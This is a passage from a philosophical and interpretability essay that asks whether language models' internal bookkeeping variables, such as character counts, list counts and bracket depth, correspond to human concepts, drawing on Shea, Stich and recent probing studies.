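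The line-breaking decision combines variables in a more limited way. In comparing kinds of representational structure, Shea gives the example of the honeybee's dance. The angle of the dance indicates the direction of nectar, and the number of waggles indicates its distance. Each can be right or wrong independently. Similarly, Haiku's estimate of the characters remaining can be right while its estimate of the next word's length is wrong. Haiku combines the two estimates to determine whether the word fits, but this doesn't show that it could combine either with anything else.

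One test for greater generality is whether different ordered quantities share a representation. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, tested this in Qwen2.5-1.5B with linear probes for the order of digits, months and size words from "tiny" to "gigantic". The probes' directions were nearly perpendicular in every layer, with cosine similarities between −0.2 and 0.2. Singh concludes that the model has a separate axis for each domain and no general direction for order.

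This is weak evidence of separation. Each probe was trained on only about a dozen items, so it could have fit peculiarities of those words. The model's vectors have 1,536 dimensions, and even random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular. Singh did not intervene on the directions, so it is unclear whether the model uses them.

Haiku combines characters remaining with word length even though the two lie along different directions, so separate directions would not rule out recombination. The generality constraint requires that the same operations, such as "greater than" or "one more than", apply to many quantities. Shared attention heads would be better evidence of this than shared directions.

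Bassi and Tomar looked for such heads in their study of brackets, indentation, tables and the size of numbers. For each task, they took the 20 heads that most strongly rearrange the representation. Pairs of tasks shared between zero and eight of these heads, and none ranked in the top 20 for all four. The smallest model has 208 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share about two. An overlap of eight is more than chance would produce, but most of the heads differ. Four dictionary features in Gemma-2-2B also ranked highly for several tasks, but they mainly detect a value of zero. Bassi and Tomar interpret them as signals for the beginning of a structure rather than for position in general.

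The heads that Dunefsky and colleagues found are more general because they work for both requested and inferred lengths, but these are all still lengths of text.

### One number for pictures and text

People use the same concept of 75 for stones in a picture and letters in a list. To test whether a model does too, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model from scratch to count letters in text up to 99, but black stones in pictures of a Go board only up to 49. The trained model counted letters perfectly up to 99, so it could write the numbers from 50 to 99. It also counted stones perfectly up to 49, but above that its accuracy fell to 0%. It sometimes answered 49 or a small number such as 5 or 6, and sometimes gave no answer.

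Pang and colleagues then switched off attention heads one by one to find a minimal set for each task. In 73.58% of cases, the sets for pictures and text had no head in common. The researchers conclude that the model has separate representations of quantity for pictures and text.

However, the model may need different heads just to collect information from pictures and from text, even if both later contribute to the same representation. Some overlap is suggested by another experiment, in which the researchers trained the model to judge whether a picture and a list contained the same number of items, again with at most 49 stones in the training pictures. With 50 to 99 stones, the model was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Unless it relied on some other cue, it must have been able to compare the two quantities.

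The model could therefore relate a quantity of stones to a quantity of letters but could not name the quantity. A person with the concept of 75 can do both. This failure comes closer to violating the generality constraint than the separate heads do, because it shows a combination that the model fails to make.

Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model, also counts letters far better than stones. Its accuracy on pictures falls sharply beyond about five stones. But Pang and colleagues searched for separate heads only in the small model, so it remains unknown whether the larger one also has them.

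### Whether the variables reach explicit answers

Inserting "@@" into a line can change which of two lines Haiku calls shorter, so its line measurements affect at least one kind of explicit answer. This error is better evidence that the model can access those measurements than a correct answer would be, because a model could answer correctly by a separate method. The same insertion also disrupts line breaking, which suggests that the answer depends on the same counting heads as the line break.

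But Stich requires much more of a belief than access to one kind of answer. Information about binocular disparity also affects what people report, but only by changing how far away things look to them. Researchers could test whether Haiku's count is more flexible by telling the model to write "blue" if the current line has more than 50 characters and "red" otherwise, then replacing the represented count with a different one. If the answer changed to match the new count, the model could use the count as a premise for an arbitrary rule.

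They could also tell the model to ignore "@@". People who know that the two lines in the arrowhead illusion are equal can say so, but they still see a difference. If the model's explicit answers became right while its line breaks stayed wrong, it would similarly have correct information about the line that did not change its measurement.

It is also possible to report something without being able to reason with it. A later discussion with the same title as Stich's paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who would judge a grammatical rule to be true but would not draw the conclusion about Chomsky from it. Similarly, a model might give the right character count when asked but fail to use it in the blue-or-red test.

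Some list counts, such as those Dai and Fan read from the last token with a probe, don't pass even the narrower test of affecting an answer.

Pang and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether each square of a board in a picture held a black stone, then added up its results. The total was correct for up to 120 stones, even when the model gave a wrong answer. Because the researchers did the adding, the result shows that the image vectors contain the location of every stone, but not that they contain the total. The model does use this information within the range it learned, since masking between one and five stones in its internal vectors lowered its answer by exactly that number.

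### What bookkeeping variables imply about human concepts

A model trained on human language may acquire human concepts, but it can also learn variables most writers never think about, such as character counts, because its training texts reflect the machines and programs that arranged them. A program that wraps emails at 72 characters has to track line length, and Haiku learned to continue the pattern it left. A person who received the same text as a sequence of integers would need a similar variable. In this case, the model has learned that text has a layout, which is little evidence of how it represents dogs or justice.

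Attention sinks are even less relevant, because they depend on the architecture, and a gate on each attention head can nearly remove them. A sink is part of how the model operates, much as blood pressure is part of how the body operates, so it isn't an alien concept.

These variables count against the stronger claim that everything a model represents corresponds to a human concept. They also show why that assumption can mislead researchers, as with the plausible but incomplete feature labels in T-Tech's study. Human minds also contain much that is not conceptual, such as binocular disparity, so a model could have both human concepts and variables of this kind. The gap between pictures and text is more relevant to the debate, because humans do have a concept of number.

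A model can also develop a human-like representation without any human language. Singh trained one-layer transformers on 10 to 20 arbitrary tokens with a hidden order, using only comparisons between neighbors. At their best, the models could also compare distant tokens, and they represented the tokens in order roughly along a line. Their predictions were more confident for pairs that were further apart, an effect that psychologists have found in people and animals. This resemblance must come from the task and the training method. With further training, both the order along the line and the accuracy on distant pairs deteriorated.

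Where human and machine concepts differ, new words might help. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should invent words for machine concepts, and words that teach machines human concepts more precisely. To demonstrate this, they trained a model to respond to a new word that controls the length of its answers.

Most bookkeeping variables don't need a new word, since phrases like "characters remaining" are already precise. New words might be more useful for the pieces a model uses to build these variables. For example, no ordinary word covers both 5 and 17 characters remaining, two cases that one of Haiku's boundary heads barely distinguishes. But a word that controls a model's behavior doesn't necessarily name a concept the model already had. The length word could work by making answers more detailed or more repetitive.

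The table shows whether each main variable has a human counterpart in each of the three senses. It treats use, recombination and access as separate tests of the variable's role in the model.

| Variable | Human word | In human minds | Used by the model | Recombination | Effect on explicit answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | "Column number" | People usually see the end of the line instead | Yes, in Haiku | With line width; wider use untested | "@@" can distort comparisons of length |
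| Characters remaining | A phrase, but no single word | People estimate the space by eye | Yes, in Haiku | With the length of the next word; wider use untested | Untested |
| Order index | "First", "second" | People remember order | Yes, in several models | Links many kinds of people and objects | Helps determine answers about who has what |
| Number of items in a list | "Count" | People count or estimate | In some models | Depends on the symbol; partly separate for pictures in a small model | Only in some models and at some tokens |
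| Bracket depth | "Nesting depth" | Sentences rarely nest more than three levels deep | Yes, together with bracket type, in Pythia-1B | Untested | Untested |
| Remaining output length | A phrase, but no single word | Speakers may have a rough sense of it | Readable, but use not established | Untested | Untested |
| Attention sink | Engineering term only | No established counterpart | Often necessary, but represents nothing in the text | Not applicable | Not applicable |
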